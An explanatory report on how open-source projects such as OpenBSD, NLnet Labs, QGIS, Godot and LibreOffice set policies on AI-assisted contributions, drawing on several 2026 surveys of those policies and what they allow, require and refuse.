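OpenBSD has a much better argument if the code belongs to the people who wrote ext4 for Linux. Their work is under the GPL, so a driver derived from it could not go into OpenBSD under a permissive licence. De Grivel said in his defence that no one had read any Linux source files. The AI assistants asked to look at them perhaps five times, and he always refused. He says most of the code came from OpenBSD's existing driver for ext2, an older Linux file system.

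His refusals kept Linux files out of the assistant's working material, but they could not remove whatever the model had learned in training. Linux is among the most widely copied source code, and it would be surprising if the companies had left it out of the training data. In an ordinary clean-room project, the programmers who write the new code have never seen the old code, and nobody can promise the same for a commercial model.

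One detail in the log supports de Grivel. ext4 protects its records with a checksum that Linux calculates in a non-standard way, and de Grivel spent days working out how with ChatGPT. A model that was reproducing the Linux driver would presumably have got this right at once. This is evidence about only one function, and comparing the whole driver with Linux's would be more convincing.

The developers had good reason to be wary of a complete ext4 driver, though the lack of an owner was the weaker part of their case. Another reason was De Grivel's inexperience. He wrote that he lacked knowledge of OpenBSD's internals and had "managed to push features through anyway", which is close to what Band complains about. Somebody would have had to maintain thousands of lines of kernel code after he lost interest.

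It is unclear whether OpenBSD has accepted other AI-written code since March. Some outsiders had counted on it to stay free of such code. OSnews' *openbsd and slopcode raindrop to a torrent* describes an earlier view of OpenBSD as a last refuge, since no Linux distribution can avoid the AI-assisted code in the kernel.

### One fix, sent to all three

Suppose a researcher uses a model to examine a program and finds that the program doesn't check the length stated in an incoming message. The model writes a six-line check and a test that fails without the check and passes with it. She understands the fix, confirms that it works and discloses that a model wrote it.

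| Where she sends it | What happens to the model's six lines | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | maintainers review them and can merge them | she understands the code and writes any comments herself |
| NLnet Labs | the team reads them as a clue and writes its own fix | a person must have written the code |
| OpenBSD, on the argument of March 2026 | the project can't import them | nobody can license them |

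KeePassXC would treat the fix much as EFF would, and would label it if a model had written most of it.

NLnet Labs gives up very little by not accepting finished patches for a fix this small. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that judging a report takes hours or days, while the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. The Unbound team therefore most needs help with assessment. ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, finds in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that reports made with AI often get the severity wrong even when the bug is real. NLnet Labs requires reporters to check both the bug and its severity before writing in.

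A developer who types a length check has had to decide that it belongs there, even if the lines are almost the same as the model's. They probably will be if the developer has just read the model's version, since there may be only one sensible way to write the check. The rule can look a little silly in such a case, and it would be a poor way to avoid copying, but copying isn't what NLnet Labs is worried about.

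OpenBSD's argument doesn't apply well to the six lines, because code so short and obvious contains almost nothing to license. The developers were discussing a whole driver and may well be less strict about a small repair. If they aren't, one of them can write the check after reading the report.

The choice of rule matters more when the repair is large. The path checks in rsync 3.4.3 stopped the attacks they targeted and came with tests, but they still broke people's backups. Under EFF's rule, an outsider could submit a change like that, and a small team would have to think of the uses the outsider had missed. NLnet Labs would have its own developers design the repair, which would take longer and leave the flaw open in the meantime. Those developers would know the program better than any outsider, but they could still miss some uses, as Tridgell did with rsync.

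## How common each kind of policy is

Debian, EFF and NLnet Labs are unusual in having written rules about what they accept. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 active GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to repositories they like, and found rules about AI in only 245, or about 12%. They looked for files devoted to AI policy, contribution guidelines that mentioned AI, and rules in the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. They probably missed a few rules. For example, of the 775 repositories with agent files, they examined only the 118 whose files contained the word "policy".

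Most of the rules are new. Hora and colleagues traced 92 files devoted to AI policy among the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. Early that year, *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found explicit rules in 37 of the 800 most-starred repositories, after excluding those that contain no software. Part of the increase may come from differences in how the two studies searched.

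### What the written rules allow

Hora and colleagues added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, which brought the total to 281. They classified each policy by hand. Two of the researchers separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the decisions.

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% (42 policies) forbid it. Even if all 42 bans came from the 2,000 popular repositories, only about 2% of those repositories would have one. Explicit permission is also rare, because most projects have no written policy on AI.

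Projects that allow AI-assisted code usually set conditions. About two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, meaning contributors must understand, review or test what they submit. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% hold them responsible for the result. Few are as relaxed as the policy of Gemini Voyager, a browser add-on that doesn't require contributors to understand every line their agent wrote.

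Projects are stricter about AI in conversation than in code. Of the 119 policies that cover comments and discussions, 78 forbid AI there. Several of those projects accept AI-assisted code but want a person to answer reviewers' questions. Policies on bug and security reports are almost evenly divided, with 44 permitting AI and 41 forbidding it.

Projects have no common standard for disclosing AI use. RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, asks contributors to name the assistant and its model in an "Assisted-by" line. Requests, a popular Python library, requires them to remove any line that credits a model as co-author, which some assistants add automatically.

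### Why the surveys give different figures

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found policies less favourable to AI. It examined 1,000 popular repositories and identified 118 policies, of which 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, is a hand-compiled survey that grew from 32 organisations to 86 by June 2026 as readers sent in more policies.

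| Survey | Rules examined | Where they came from | Allow AI in code | Refuse or discourage it | Require disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 67, as of February 2026 | 37 from the 800 most-starred repositories, 30 by following links | 79% | 21% | – |
| Hora and Robbes | 118, published in May 2026 | 1,000 popular repositories | 78% | 22% | 51% |
| RedMonk | 72, up to June 2026 | hand-picked organisations and readers' tips | most | – | – |
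| Hora and colleagues | 281, published in September 2026 | 2,000 popular repositories and 36 well-known projects | 83.3% | 14.9% | 48.8% |

Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive, but this is weak evidence because the categories changed. The first study counted projects that discouraged AI, including the social network Mastodon, which at the time wrote only that it did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions. The second counted projects that forbade it. The second sample also included less popular projects.

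Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by how they reason about AI. Fourteen exclude AI-generated material on principle, 40 accept it under special conditions, and 13, including curl, apply the same quality rules to all code. Of the 40 that accept it conditionally, 43% refuse some kinds of AI contribution, such as pull requests that a model generated entirely, so whether they count as permissive depends on the question being asked. Yang and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how common each approach is, since they deliberately looked for projects with rules and followed links from one policy to the next.

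RedMonk's survey has a similar weakness, because its list of projects partly reflects what its readers care about. RedMonk reports that bans have spread from low-level system software to desktop programs and games, and names GIMP, gedit, LÖVE, OpenTTD, the code-hosting software Forgejo and Asahi Linux. Bans probably have spread, but all six projects entered the survey in a single update in April, after tips from two readers.

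Popular GitHub repositories are not typical of open source either. Half of those with a policy in the September study have more than 27,000 stars, and half have at least 328 contributors. Very small projects have little reason to write a policy. Several of the projects that encourage AI are themselves AI tools, which raises the share of favourable rules. Some of the projects most opposed to AI are developed outside GitHub. The developers of the programming language Zig moved it to Codeberg, where they expected fewer violations of their ban on AI because GitHub promoted its AI features so heavily. Hora and colleagues had to add Zig by hand.

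The figures also go out of date quickly. Meilisearch, a search engine, asked only for disclosure when Hora and colleagues recorded its policy. By 11 November it refused all AI-generated content in outside contributions, according to Open Source Says No. NetBox, which companies use to document their networks, removed its ban and added instructions for coding agents.

### Rules and practice

A written rule doesn't show what contributors do. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao et al., 2025) searched more than 250,000 repositories for places where developers openly stated that AI had created something. It found 1,292 such statements, in only 156 repositories. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, used coding agents in early 2026. The two studies looked for different things at different times, but the gap is too large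 for disclosure to be a good measure of use. The kernel's credit lines had the same weakness.

The surveys also do not show how maintainers enforce their rules. Yang and colleagues worked from public documents and did not interview maintainers. A project with a strict policy may quietly merge a good AI-assisted fix, and one with no policy may reject any contribution that looks AI-generated.

### The reasons projects give

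| Reason | Example | Place in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | FastAPI, a Python tool for building web services, calls low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort" | the most consistent complaint about code in Yang and colleagues; with quality, the main concern of most policies in RedMonk |
| Quality | Metasploit, a security testing tool, received AI-assisted work that "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did" | closely tied to reviewers' time in both |
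| Copyright | NetBSD and, until December 2026, QEMU | a typical reason for refusing AI altogether in Yang and colleagues; secondary in most policies, according to RedMonk |
| Ethics | Gentoo, whose complaints include the use of copyrighted work for training | not among the seven areas of concern in Yang and colleagues; RedMonk rates it for each policy |

No survey counts how often projects give the consent objection as a reason for their policies. RedMonk includes consent in its ethics rating, along with transparency, the environment and community values, so a policy could score highly without mentioning training data. Yang and colleagues have a category for copyright and licences, but it covers what the project might unlawfully distribute, not whether the original programmers consented. Hora and colleagues recorded what each policy required and did not count reasons. They did sort the explanations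 given for 31 policy changes into six groups, none of which concerned ethics.

Maintainers therefore rarely cite consent as a reason for their rules, but this doesn't mean that few care about it. Loupe's developer had this objection but left it out of the rule. In June, Even Rouault, a developer of the free mapping program QGIS, offered an explanation in *Tightening AI submission policy?* (2026). Rouault wrote that people see non-technical objections as "political" and that projects generally avoid such subjects because they are divisive. A maintainer who wants a rule to pass has good reason to talk about review time instead.

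Another reply in *Tightening AI submission policy?* separated AI's effects on a project, such as poor code and unclear licences, from wider concerns, such as abusive scraping and the environment. QGIS had addressed only the effects on the project, and the person who wrote the reply saw no need to go further yet.

### QGIS: from a condition to a proposed ban

QGIS had no AI policy at the start of 2026. In January, Rouault noticed vibe-coded pull requests and suggested borrowing the rule of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, which requires a "human in the loop". Martin Dobias opposed anything stricter. In *"Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, Dobias (2026) compared AI to a debugger and asked where a ban would begin, for instance whether a developer could discuss a design with a chatbot. On 17 February, Rouault (2026) asked for votes in *Call for vote on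 QEP 408 "AI tool use policy"*, and QGIS adopted the rule.

Six weeks later another developer, Nyall Dawson, thought it was too weak. *Floating an idea* (Dawson, 2026) proposed banning AI for everyone except the core developers. Dawson stressed that the proposal had nothing to do with social or environmental concerns. In Dawson's own tests, every tool, including Claude and Gemini, had sometimes invented things or produced convoluted code. Using one safely required knowledge of the whole program, which only the core developers were known to have. People rely on QGIS for projects with budgets in the millions and for work where lives may be at risk. Dawson admitted that the rule was imperfect but could think of no other practical way to separate careful from careless work, and did not want to leave that to overworked reviewers.

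Natsis (2026), in *Floating an idea*, agreed, pointing to a queue of about 100 pull requests. Someone had objected that QGIS already treated newcomers badly and that privileges for core developers would make this worse. Natsis thought QGIS was so welcoming that it now attracted AI contributions. Sutton (2026), in *Floating an idea*, asked what the ban would cover, since QGIS also has documentation, translations and many smaller repositories.

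In June, after a conflict among the developers of PostGIS, which adds maps to a database, Dawson (2026), in *Tightening AI submission policy?*, recommended a different rule, the one used by GDAL, a library for reading map data. GDAL's policy bans agents and vibe coding and lets contributors use a model only as a better form of line completion or for repetitive edits that an ordinary program could make. GDAL had adopted it that spring, according to Rouault (2026), in *RFC 111*.

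*Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026), a follow-up to a September discussion, went further and proposed changing the policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED". It is unclear whether QGIS has adopted this. The proposal's description doesn't mention an exemption for core developers. Dawson's argument from March would not justify banning them, because it relied on their ability to judge a model's output. But a rule that treats everyone alike is simpler and avoids the complaint about privileges.

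### Godot: teaching people who might stay

Dawson also wanted to borrow a clause from Godot, a free video game engine. The clause allowed contributors to use AI if they understood the code and disclosed which parts they had not fully written. Eight days later, on 30 June, the Godot Foundation announced a stricter policy.

The foundation had too few qualified reviewers, a problem it said it had "successfully ignored" until AI increased the number of pull requests. It also complained about morale. Volunteers put up with tedious reviewing because they may be teaching a future maintainer, but a model doesn't learn from their comments.

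Under the new rules, people must write all substantial code themselves. They may use AI for minor jobs such as code completion or find and replace, but must disclose it. They may not send AI-written messages to maintainers, though they may use machine translation on their own writing. Godot already banned people automatically for using autonomous agents or vibe coding.

Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests, whether or not they use AI, needs a maintainer's explicit permission to add a feature or reorganise a large amount of code. The foundation wants newcomers to start with bug fixes and documentation, where they can learn the code and earn trust. The rule is a sensible way to limit review work, since a maintainer can refuse an unwanted feature before anyone has written it, but it also makes honest beginners wait because of what other people did.

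Replies to the announcement were mostly favourable, judging by the opening post of *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* on the engine's forum. Regular users of that forum are not the people most likely to lose by the change. Godot's policy also shows how much the survey categories simplify, since it allows contributors to use a model to complete a line of code but not to write a function.

### GitHub lets projects close the door

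Other projects have stopped taking pull requests from strangers. tldraw, a drawing tool, began closing them automatically and described this as "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools". GitHub has since added a setting that lets maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators, people the project already allows to change its code (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). Maintainers can also limit who opens issues.

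Hora and colleagues found only three policies that rule out pull requests. The true number of projects that do so is probably higher, because a project can block them with a GitHub setting without writing a policy. When a project does this, outsiders can still copy the code and change it. PocketBase, a small database program, has turned off outside pull requests because of AI spam and asks people to open an issue with a link to their own copy instead. The maintainers can then look at the change if the problem interests them, and they don't build up a queue they feel obliged to clear.

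Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but do nothing about trust. Both the XZ Utils back door and the malicious releases of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from trusted accounts. Chiang is right, and the limits could even make the trust problem worse over time if they leave a project with fewer people to share the work and check each other.

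LibreOffice has so far stayed open to contributions from the public. Saunders (2026), in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, calls projects that close to the public "invite-only" clubs and hopes LibreOffice will never have to become one. LibreOffice's policy of 24 November favours code written by people but does not reject a valuable change just because its author used a model at some point. Saunders adds that LibreOffice, like Libreboot, already depends on outside code written with AI help.

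### What the limits do to newcomers

Some projects restrict AI only for beginners. mypy, which checks Python programs for certain errors, is neutral about AI in general but closes pull requests from new contributors if a model wrote most of the code. In the discussion *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, contributors to SciPy, a scientific library, considered barring first-timers from submitting AI-written code. One participant replied that people can make low-effort contributions without AI, for example by running a spelling checker over the code, and preferred to close all low-effort work. That rule is fairer, but a reviewer has to look at each change before applying it. Among the policy changes that Hora and colleagues collected, two barred AI from issues labelled as easy and supplied with instructions, which reserves those issues for people who want practice.

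Most of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected were small, so a rule like Godot's against unapproved features would probably have stopped only some of them. They also came from very few projects, so another project that shuts out newcomers may be protecting itself from a problem it doesn't have.

Their collection contains only pull requests that maintainers complained about, so it cannot be used to measure the harm the limits do. It leaves out beginners who used an assistant, understood the result and sent a useful fix, and people who read a strict policy and went elsewhere. Hora and colleagues consider it an open question whether projects can keep restricting newcomers without harming themselves in the long run. Projects with such limits could begin to answer it by comparing how many first-time contributors returned to make a second change before and after the rule.
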